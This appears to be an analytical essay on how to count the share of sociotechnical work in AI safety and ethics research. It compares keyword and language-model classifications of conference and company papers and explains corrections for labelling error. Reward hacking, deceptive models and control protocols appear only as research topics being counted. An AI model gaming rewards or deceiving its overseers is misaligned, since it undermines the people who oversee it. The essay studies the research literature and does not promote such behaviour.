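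Measuring the balance of safety research requires using safety papers as the denominator. Strauss and colleagues did not publish each topic's share of safety papers, but they did report what percentage of the papers on each topic counted as safety research. The last column below gives an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of papers on each topic by that percentage.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research | Estimated safety papers |
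|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% | 16 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% | 23 |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 55% | 29 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% | 19 |
| Behavioural risks | 16 | 6 | 38% | 8 |
| Commerce (advertising, hiring) | 16 | 5 | 28% | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% | 5 |
| Sum of rows | 220 | 70 | | 114 |

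About 114 of the 693 safety papers, or 16%, therefore concerned a high-risk topic. A few papers match more than one topic. The rows add up to 290 papers and the totals in the text add up to 284, so counting each paper once would lower the estimate to no less than about 15.5%.

The published percentages combine companies and universities, so the separate estimates below are rougher and assume that the same percentages apply to both.

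| Calculation | Companies | Universities | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: papers on high-risk topics ÷ all generative AI papers | 67 ÷ 1,527 = 4% | 217 ÷ 3,578 = 6% | 284 ÷ 5,105 = 6% |
| Estimated: safety papers on those topics ÷ all safety papers | 32 ÷ 255 = 12% | 82 ÷ 438 = 19% | 114 ÷ 693 = 16% |

Companies still have a lower share than universities after the change of denominator, so this part of the argument holds. But a reader might conclude from 12% that these subjects are a minor part of the companies' safety research, and from 4% that the companies hardly study them.

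Neither percentage measures the share of sociotechnical work, because the search sorted papers by topic and so included a lot of model-centred work. A benchmark of finance questions would match. So would a paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training, because "reward hacking" was on the behavioural list. Research on hallucinations, where a model presents invented facts, usually examines the model's outputs. Without the accuracy row, the estimate falls from 12% to about 7% for companies, and to about 12% for companies and universities together.

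The search also missed relevant papers. Its medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms might not have matched. A study of lonely teenagers and their AI companions would have matched only if its abstract contained a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive". The search had no terms for schools or courts. These omissions lower the share, the benchmarks raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

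Counting citations instead of papers hardly changes the published result. Papers on the eight topics received about 4% of the companies' citations and 6% of the universities'. But the citation totals are incomplete. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the main entry for one OpenAI paper on training with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have increased OpenAI's total by roughly three-quarters.

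### Tests of systems in use

Testing was one of the companies' two largest areas of safety research. To see how many testing papers examined systems after people had started using them, Strauss and colleagues gave the titles and abstracts to two AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The models classed between 15% and 35% of the testing papers as post-deployment work, which one model defined as work that used data from real use, studies of users or live monitoring. The proportions were similar for companies and universities.

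This classification comes closer than the keyword search to what critics care about, because it is based on the evidence the researchers used, but it is much less precise. Both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude moved most of these to the pre-deployment group only when the team pressed it. The models mainly searched for words and combinations of words, and the paper doesn't report that people checked the results. The range supports the claim that most tests took place before deployment, but it is too wide to measure a change over time.

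In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues placed 14.4% of evaluations in their two outer layers. Those layers would include a study of volunteers using an unreleased chatbot, even though the system isn't in use, so the two results shouldn't be combined.

### Counts since then

The most recent count of company papers, by the Future of Life Institute, is narrower. It includes only technical safety research that nine companies published from 2023 to the end of May 2026 and that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm. Anthropic had 46 publications, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai had none.

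The institute did not divide the 127 publications by topic. It excluded research on hallucinations, the largest group of company papers in the keyword search by Strauss and colleagues. A study of how a chatbot affects its users' working lives would probably have been excluded too. The count therefore shows which companies publish research on extreme risks, but it does not help estimate the sociotechnical share.

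Much of the data comes from a list that Zach Stein-Perlman started with help from Delaney and Guest and maintained until July 2025. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he described his selection as more opinionated than theirs and more focused on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). He mostly ignored papers that companies wrote with outside researchers, so joint work with a hospital or university could easily be missing. He also admitted that his decisions about what to include were somewhat inconsistent.

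The yearly numbers also depend on how willing a company is to publish. Anthropic's count rose from 7 publications in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024 and thought competition might partly explain it. The decline may extend beyond Google DeepMind, since *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) describes a falling share of industry-affiliated papers at five AI conferences up to 2024. If companies hold back work on some subjects more than others, the mix of subjects in their publications will change even if the mix in their research stays the same.

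*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which is newer than either survey by topic, searched the technical reports and system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) for seven families of American and Chinese models, from 2022 to 2025. Hate speech, harmful content and factual errors appeared from early on, and coverage of cyberattacks and weapons grew in the last two years. The documents contained very little about addiction or deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Strauss and colleagues, who left out system cards, also found no paper on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. The agreement is useful because the two teams searched different documents, although both relied on keywords.

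### Why companies might study the model first

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and ideology. Companies hold the best evidence about how people use their products, including conversation logs and incident reports. On this view, they also have the strongest reasons not to publish what they find, because a finding of harm could reduce sales, attract regulators or help someone suing the company. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright cases against model developers.

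Many early advocates of alignment research worried about existential risk from machines that act on their own, and that concern makes the model the obvious thing to study. Strauss and colleagues think this ideology shaped the companies' research and later spread to universities.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer a longer list of causes, which they say rests heavily on their own perception. They agree about commercial interests and add that companies prioritize harms the law already covers. They also think researchers prefer problems that are easy to identify and likely to produce quick results. A violent image is visible in a single output, while a gradual loss of skill may become apparent only after months of use. They argue that academics follow the companies' agenda because the companies have the money, the computers and much of the talent.

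Comparing companies with universities partly tests these explanations. Universities don't sell chatbots, so if fear of lawsuits were the main reason for the low share, academics should write about these topics far more often than companies do. Their share is only somewhat higher, at 6% against 4%. Something else must also be holding academics back, plausibly a lack of access to companies' data. The ideas and habits that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe would also affect both groups.

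The commercial explanation fits some topics better than others. Hallucinations and coding errors annoy customers, and they appear in 1.6% of company papers but only 0.8% of university papers. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and it appears in 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. Both differences are roughly what one would expect if companies studied the faults that make a product less useful. But behavioural risks and disclosure, where a company might have the most to hide, each account for between 0.4% and 0.5% of the papers in both groups. The company figures for those two topics are based on only six and seven papers, so the similarity could be due to chance.

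The gap in medicine is almost as wide as the one in misinformation, with 53 papers from universities and 9 from companies. Incentives may have little to do with it, since Stanford, New York University and Washington all have medical schools, whose staff already have access to a hospital they can study.

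## Counting papers at research conferences

Conference papers are in some ways easier to count than company publications. The proceedings list every accepted paper, so the total doesn't depend on what a company puts on its website, and a language model can read tens of thousands of titles and abstracts at little cost. But someone still has to decide which papers are about safety. ETO, a group at Georgetown University that tracks trends in AI research, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and had to write its own. Other teams have also written their own definitions, and a paper that meets one often doesn't meet another.

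### Counts that define safety narrowly

A 2026 count covered 55,794 papers accepted by three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, which here meant research on the most advanced models and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It put ethics and fairness in a separate class, and the reliability of ordinary models in another. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability had 657 papers, alignment training (adjusting a model's behaviour to fit what people want) had 457, multi-agent safety had 45, and policy and governance had 26.

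None of the 17 subdomains is for sociotechnical work. The closest two, multi-agent safety and policy, together make up 3% of the safety papers, but that isn't a usable estimate of the sociotechnical share. A multi-agent paper may involve only programs playing an abstract game, and a study of how nurses supervise a chatbot would have to go under another subdomain, such as scalable oversight, if the language model classified it as safety at all.

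Silva and Serena Oduro covered more conferences and recorded each paper's evidence as well as its subject. They analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 76.5% came from four machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from three conferences on natural language processing (software that handles human language), and 2.5% from three conferences on ethics and society, including FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

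They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They defined AI ethics as research on the harm AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. A third class covered the reliability of narrower models, and a fourth all other machine learning.

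Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition to see which research fit the idea of safety in leading AI developers' published frameworks. These frameworks set out when a model needs extra safeguards. Most concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no threshold for discrimination. The definition is reasonable for that purpose, but it excludes some sociotechnical work before the counting begins. A study of doctors who rely too heavily on a chatbot would probably go into ethics or general machine learning, because the doctors' mistakes involve neither misuse nor a loss of control over the system.

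Silva and Oduro labelled the papers in two stages. First, a cheap language model screened every title and abstract for possible safety and ethics papers and kept 8,374. It was instructed to keep doubtful papers, since the next stage could remove wrong inclusions but not recover dropped papers. A second model then labelled these, using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper and recorded the methods, the evidence and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. After dropping papers in which the concern was a side issue, Silva and Oduro had 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. They checked samples of the labels by hand and with a different model.

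Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training accounted for 72% of the safety papers. There were 21 papers on policy and governance, 19 on multi-agent safety and 13 on auditing and outside evaluation. Only 28 papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways of controlling a model that may be working against its developers, although dangers like these are the main public argument for AI safety. People who worry most about catastrophes could therefore use this corpus to argue that their subject is neglected, just as people who worry most about hospitals could. A small share of conference papers is weak evidence that researchers consider a subject unimportant.

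### What evidence the papers use

The two groups differ most clearly in their methods and evidence. A paper can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Share of 2,182 safety papers | Share of 4,226 ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
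| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |

Ethics papers were about nine times as likely as safety papers to use participant data, and twelve times as likely to involve an audit. These figures fit the critics' description of safety research as model-centred. But about nine in ten ethics papers had no participant data either, and more than two-thirds used automated metrics. An ethics label is therefore weak evidence that the researchers observed anyone using an AI system.

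Silva and Oduro also recorded whether an abstract mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. General references to "harmful content" or to catastrophe did not count. Of the safety papers, 246 (11.3%) mentioned such harm, compared with 3,286 (77.8%) of the ethics papers. Within safety, the proportion was 2% for interpretability, 5% for scalable oversight, 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming and 46% for auditing and outside evaluation, though that last subdomain had only 13 papers. The overall proportion hardly changed between 2020–22 and 2023–25, even though safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

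Their own question was about racism. They drew on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as the standard for humanity. They derived three expectations from her work and stated which results would contradict them. They expected research on racial harm to be absent from the conferences where safety papers appear, safety researchers to rely on measurements of models, and papers about racial harm to describe it as bias rather than as a safety problem.

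The counts matched all three expectations. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities. In the whole corpus, 254 papers focused on race. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only three of the 254 used safety vocabulary to describe the racial harm.

The codebook's rule on social bias explains some of this, but not the difference in vocabulary, because the language model recorded each abstract's wording separately from its class. Silva and Oduro think the wording differs because the field treats harm as catastrophe or as bias depending on who suffers it. But authors also choose words and conferences to suit the reviewers they expect, and a count of abstracts can't separate the two explanations.

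### From 1% to 66% in one corpus

Between 1% and 66% of the papers in this corpus count as sociotechnical, depending on the rule. The calculations below use the published figures. Where Silva and Oduro gave only a percentage, the number of papers is an estimate.

A strict count might include only safety papers with participant data, which make up 1.1% of the 2,182 safety papers, or about 24. If papers that use deployed systems or audits were also included, the share could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.3%, or at most about 50 papers. The exact share can't be calculated because the published percentages don't show how many papers belong to more than one of these groups.

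Counting every safety paper that mentions harm to people would raise the numerator to 246 and the share to 11%, with the same denominator. A paper would then qualify with a single sentence in its abstract, whereas the earlier count required data from participants.

Ethics papers could also be counted as AI safety papers. About 414 of the 4,226 ethics papers (9.8%) have participant data, so including all the ethics papers would raise the numerator from 24 to about 438 and the denominator from 2,182 to 6,408. The share would rise from 1% to about 7%, with an equally strict rule for recognising sociotechnical work.

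If every ethics paper counts as sociotechnical and no safety paper does, the numerator is 4,226 and the share is 66%. This is the simplest version of the topic rule, with "ethics" as the only topic.

| Papers that count as sociotechnical | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with participant data | 24 ÷ 2,182 | 1% |
| Safety papers that mention harm to people | 246 ÷ 2,182 | 11% |
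| Safety and ethics papers with participant data | 438 ÷ 6,408 | 7% |
| Safety and ethics papers that mention harm to people | 3,532 ÷ 6,408 | 55% |
| All ethics papers | 4,226 ÷ 6,408 | 66% |

For safety papers alone, 1% is probably too low and 11% too high under the definition recommended earlier, which is based on what a project studies. Requiring participants excludes research on institutions that relies on documents or argument. If all 21 papers on policy and governance qualified and none had participants, the share would double to about 2%. Mentioning harm is much too easy a test, since researchers often refer to society in the first line of an abstract and then spend the paper on a benchmark. Neither figure is a strict limit. For example, a paper on how people supervise an AI system might qualify without mentioning harm.

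The 66% is the least defensible figure. The two largest ethics subdomains are privacy, with 949 papers, and allocative fairness (how things such as loans and jobs are distributed), with 883. Together they make up 43% of the ethics papers. The earlier count of fairness measures suggests that much of the fairness research is model-centred. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while more of those at FAccT and AIES deal with governance, participation and accountability.

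That figure also depends heavily on the choice of conferences and years. Without the three ethics conferences, which supply only one paper in forty, it would fall from 66% to about 57%. In 2020 the corpus had 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers, a sociotechnical share of 90% by the same rule. In 2025 it had 1,213 ethics papers and 1,282 safety papers, a share of 49%. Reporting the share alone could mislead readers, because it nearly halved in five years while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled.

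### Counts with wider boundaries

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much broader idea of safety. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one term from their lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers whose main contribution was to neither field, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% contained only safety terms ("pure" safety), 45.9% contained only ethics terms ("pure" ethics), and 9.5% contained both (mixed).

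The result depends on vocabulary. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which are common words in machine learning, so a fairness study counts as mixed if its abstract mentions validation. The ethics list includes "human-in-the-loop", a phrase for systems in which a person takes part in the decisions, though safety researchers who study oversight might well use it too. The 9.5% therefore measures shared wording. It doesn't show how many papers combine the methods of the two fields, or how many are sociotechnical, since a paper on fair algorithms and resistance to attack could count as mixed without involving any people.

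Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on the 4,317 papers that appear in both corpora. Silva and Oduro's screening model classified 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled ethics as ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, it classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two teams largely agreed about what counts as ethics but disagreed about safety, because Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety includes methods that make any model more robust or easier to explain.

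Widening the definition of safety in this way lowers the sociotechnical share if ethics papers are the numerator. Ethics papers are 66% of the combined total in the corpus with narrow safety and 46% in the corpus with broad safety, or 55% if mixed papers also count as ethics. The two corpora also cover somewhat different conferences and years, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra papers on robustness and explanation, which add to the denominator but seldom to the numerator.

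Roytburg and Miller also examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus and reported that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one camp. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts in each camp's figure but only once in the total.

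These three percentages are almost exactly consistent if every author belongs to one of the two camps, but 51% of the authors in this group had a mixed record. The calculation therefore seems to have either excluded those authors or assigned each of them to a camp, and the paper doesn't explain which. If it excluded them, the 83.1% figure overstates how separate the two fields are, because authors with mixed records are the most likely to work across the two fields.

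Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps, which they took as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration would occur in any network of this shape. The evidence that researchers prefer their own camp is better than the evidence that contact between the camps is unusually fragile. Because of that preference, anyone who builds a corpus by starting from well-known safety researchers and adding their co-authors will collect few ethics papers.

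Chalkidis and Søgaard, who found little about addiction or deskilling in company documents, also searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main computational linguistics conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 contained safety terms, and 10 concerned threats to cognitive and mental health. Among papers from 2022 to 2025, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

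The ten papers are 0.06% of all papers and about 0.5% of the safety papers. The larger percentage is a fairer measure of safety research, but the ten papers cover only cognition and mental health. The count would exclude a sociotechnical study of how a hospital assigns responsibility for an AI system's mistakes. The denominator is also broad. The safety terms included words for unfairness, toxic language and factual errors, so Silva and Oduro would have put many of the 2,000 papers in another class.

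Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check the search by hand, and they regard the numbers as a guide to general trends. Their main point would hold despite a large error. If the search had missed nine out of every ten papers on cognitive and mental health, there would still have been only about 100, or 5% of the safety papers. Such papers were also scarce outside the technical conferences. At FAccT, which welcomes critical research on AI and its effects on people, false and misleading information was again the dominant subject.

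### Whether to pool safety with ethics

Adding ethics papers to the total changes the result more than most other choices do, and researchers disagree about how closely AI ethics and AI safety belong together. Roytburg and Miller want to unite them. They note that both fields want people to be able to supervise complex systems and worry about models whose workings nobody understands, though one calls the remedy interpretability and the other transparency. They think a system has to be just to be safe, and has to be controllable to be just. They propose tests that require a model to treat groups fairly while also resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They also suggest that safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help shape it, to find out which human values an AI system should follow.

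In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broader idea of safety. They think tying the field to human extinction may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety research involves, and turn people who doubt the extinction arguments against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found researchers working on a wide range of practical problems. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with the undesirable behaviour of AI agents, a category that included work on existential risk.

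Their review supports the claim that safety research was broader than its public image, at least up to November 2023, when their search ended. It gives less support to the idea that this broader research was more sociotechnical. Every paper from the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on statistics. They also excluded papers whose findings applied only to one area of use. That rule makes sense for a survey of general methods, but it would remove many studies of a particular hospital, court or workplace. They left the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" for further research.

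One of the two main difficulties with pooling is that the fields disagree about priorities, and a combined total hides this. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from the ethics side that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. A complaint from the safety side is that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Neither objection depends on how many papers each field publishes, so adding the totals doesn't resolve them.

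Pooling also changes the question. The critics' complaint is about what AI safety researchers study. If those researchers rarely study institutions, a large number of FAccT papers by other people doesn't change that. It does show that somebody is doing the work, which may matter more to a funder.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers, all from AIES and FAccT, with 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from the publications of laboratories and individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts and labelled the risks and remedies in each. Participatory methods were common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers, while inspecting a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble was common in safety papers and absent from ethics papers. Pooling the two sets would hide this difference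 and make both methods appear moderately popular.

The nearly equal totals in that comparison don't measure the share, because they result from the choice of sources. The ethics papers came only from AIES and FAccT, so adding law or philosophy journals would have increased their number. The safety papers again excluded those specific to one area of application. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labeled "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice, though they considered it a natural meeting point for the fields.

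Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together on shared problems and state openly where they disagree, without merging the two fields. The pair found shared problems including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and a lack of openness about training data, though the fields often approach them differently. For example, safety researchers want explanations of a model's decisions mainly to prevent failures, while ethics researchers also want them to help people hold somebody responsible after a failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also criticize polite separation, in which each field keeps to its own subjects and neglects questions that fall between them.

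Silva and Oduro compare the two fields because both claim to protect people from AI, but they also warn against treating their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on the safety field's existing terms. Doing so would raise the safety field's sociotechnical share by relabeling papers, even if no safety researcher had changed methods.

It is better to apply one strict rule to both fields and publish their separate results alongside the combined one. Under such a rule, an algorithm for private data analysis doesn't count as a study of people merely because it appeared under ethics. For participant data in this corpus, the shares are 1.1% for safety, 9.8% for ethics and 6.8% for the two combined. A critic of the safety field can use the first figure, and a funder looking for gaps across both fields can use the last.

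A count of safety papers that leaves out ethics would miss some research on the consequences of safety work. Silva and Oduro found papers on toxic-language filters and alignment training, which developers use to make models safer. The papers were presented as ethics research and reported that these methods can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English.

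## How labelling errors distort a small share

A team with 69,290 abstracts can't have people read every one twice, so it uses keywords or a language model and accepts some mistakes. If about half of the papers belong to a category, wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions may roughly cancel out. But if only one or two in a hundred belong, even a fairly careful labeller can report double the true share.

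### Keywords, readers and language models

Keyword searches take little effort and are easy to repeat, but they miss relevant papers and return irrelevant ones. Juric and colleagues' fairness query required the word "ethics" as well as a term such as "bias" or "discrimination", so it could miss a study of biased hiring software that discussed only employment law. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's database queries, together with a search that started from 11 influential papers, produced 2,783 papers, but only 383 met their criteria.

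Roytburg and Miller measured both missed papers and wrong matches on a set of 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. Their keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the rates of wrong matches were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The catch rates are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

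A keyword count of sociotechnical work will usually be too high at a machine-learning conference, where few papers study people. A search for "clinician" would flag a benchmark of questions that clinicians wrote, even if no clinician used the model. In journals whose authors rarely use AI safety vocabulary, the count is more likely to be too low.

A human reader can tell that benchmark from a study of clinicians, but one reader working alone makes many mistakes. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews of research on medical questions. Two people screened every abstract, and the team kept a paper if either of them chose to include it. Individual decisions conflicted with the final list 10.8% of the time. Most of these errors must have been wrong inclusions, since only 5.5% of the papers reached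 the final list and at least one of the two readers had kept each of those.

Other readers miss many relevant papers. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites studies in which individual screeners found between 47% and 90% of the relevant papers, while pairs of screeners missed at most 1%. Whether readers overcount or undercount sociotechnical work therefore depends partly on their instructions. A reader who keeps every doubtful paper will overcount it, while one who skims for obvious cases, such as surveys of hospital staff, will undercount it.

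Language models can apply a long codebook to thousands of papers, but an unclear instruction may cause the same mistake on every similar paper. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to keep doubtful papers. When one of them reviewed a sample of disputed decisions, all 18 screening errors were papers that the model should have dropped, including some that used "bias" only in its statistical sense. The instruction would inflate a sociotechnical count in the same way unless a stricter second stage followed. Prompting the model for only a paper's main contribution could instead lower the count, by excluding a paper on a new training method that the researchers also tested in a school.

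People can also review a model's labels. In the comments on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Conmy pointed to two papers that an OpenAI model had wrongly labelled as interpretability. Delaney replied that his team had already moved both to other categories. Such review saves time, but reviewers who see the model's label first may accept it too readily.

### Abstracts and single labels

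Most of the counts rely on titles and abstracts. This method lowers the sociotechnical share when researchers describe a user study only in the body of a paper, and raises it when an abstract opens by describing a hospital but the paper contains only a benchmark. In the medical projects, the teams kept 18% of papers after reading abstracts and 5.5% after reading full texts. Part of that drop came from the rule of keeping doubtful papers at the abstract stage, but it also shows that many papers can seem relevant from their abstracts and be excluded after a full reading.

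Allowing only one label per paper usually lowers the sociotechnical count, because a mixed paper may go into a technical category. Strauss and colleagues' category for post-deployment risks explicitly included persuasion and sycophancy, but the language model put several papers on those subjects, some of them well cited, under alignment and other headings. The team had to search for them separately. With several labels, a paper on sycophancy could count under both alignment and effects on users.

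### Why a rare category is fragile

Suppose a corpus has 2,000 safety papers, 40 of them (2%) are sociotechnical, and a labeller correctly identifies 80% of those 40 but wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Papers | Flagged as sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical | 40 | 32 |
| All others | 1,960 | 59 |
| Total | 2,000 | 91 |

The labeller flags 91 of the 2,000 papers, so the measured share is about 4.5%, more than twice the true figure. Only 32 of the flagged papers, about a third, belong in the category. The labeller correctly excludes about 97% of the papers outside the category, but there are so many of these that the 3% it wrongly flags outnumber the papers that belong.

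Catching more of the true cases would make the measured share less accurate. If the labeller caught all 40, the measured share would rise to 4.9%. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 3% to 1% instead would lower it to 2.6%.

The same labeller would understate a large share. If half of the papers were sociotechnical, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 sociotechnical papers and 30 of the other 1,000, giving a measured share of 41.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is about 13%, so the labeller overstates shares below that level and understates shares above it.

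*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured a common category, add-ons for AI agents that have security flaws. Its automated check caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the measured share of 26.1% was close to the corrected share of 26.5%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for a much rarer category, police reports of car crashes that mention pregnancy. It warns that when about one report in a thousand belongs to the category, false positives will outnumber true cases unless the labeller is almost perfect. The study avoided this problem by correcting for errors only within a small group of reports in which true cases were common.

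### Correcting the measured share

Anyone who knows the labeller's error rates can work backwards to the true share. The usual method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two groups that make up the flagged papers:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

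Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

- π is the true share, which the formula estimates.
- p is the measured share, here 0.0454.
- Se is the sensitivity, the proportion of true cases that the labeller catches, here 0.80.
- Sp is the specificity, the proportion of other papers that the labeller correctly leaves unflagged, here 0.97.

The calculation is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.77 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%.

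Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so the next table shows how the corrected share changes as the assumed error rates vary and the measured share stays at 4.5%.

| True cases caught | 2% of others wrongly flagged | 3% wrongly flagged | 4% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The rate of wrong flags matters most, and measuring it takes many papers from outside the category (negatives). Suppose a team checks 100 negatives and finds that the labeller wrongly flagged three. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 8%, so the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 4.4%. Checking 1,000 negatives and finding 30 wrong flags would narrow the corrected share to between 0.4% and 3.1%. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026),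 which deals with rare kinds of forbidden content, bases the size of its hand-checked samples on the number of negatives.

In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

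The formula also fails if the labeller is little better than chance, because the denominator becomes very small and the result unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the labeller flags true cases and other papers at the same rate, the denominator is zero, and the measured share contains no information about the true one.

Error rates from one set of papers may not apply to another. If Roytburg and Miller's keywords had wrongly matched 41% of the irrelevant papers in their full corpus of 102,329, about 40,000 would have passed the keyword search. Only 11,831 papers passed, so the 41% rate from the test can't be used to correct the full count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to comparisons between human peer reviews, although its test set contained no such comparisons. It describes the assumption that the error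 rates carried over as plausible but untested. A labeller tested on conference abstracts might do worse on law articles.

When a category is rare, it is simpler to read every flagged paper. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of about seven minutes to screen a full text, so one person could screen the 91 flagged papers in about 11 hours. This would remove the 59 wrong flags and leave only the missed papers to estimate. The reader could then check a random 300 of the 1,909 unflagged papers. If one of them was sociotechnical, the true share would probably lie between 1.7% and 3.4%, assuming the reader made no mistakes. This range is narrower than the one the formula gave after checking 1,000 papers.

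Some conclusions can hold even when a label's error rates are unknown. Silva and Oduro's model labelled about 24 of 2,182 safety papers (1.1%) as containing participant data, and their validation did not cover this label. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the papers without such data, nearly all of the 24 could be mistakes. But those mistakes would mean the true share is below 1.1%. For the true share to be as high as 10%, the model would have to have caught only about one in nine of the papers that had participant data.

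### Why agreement is not accuracy

Teams often report how well two labellers agree, which is easier to measure than error rates. Silva and Oduro had a second language model from another developer label samples of the papers they studied, using the same prompts, and compared the labels.

| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper at the first screen | 98% | 0.89 |
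| Motivation test: safety or ethics is at least an equal goal | 85% | 0.46 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or groups | 85% | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

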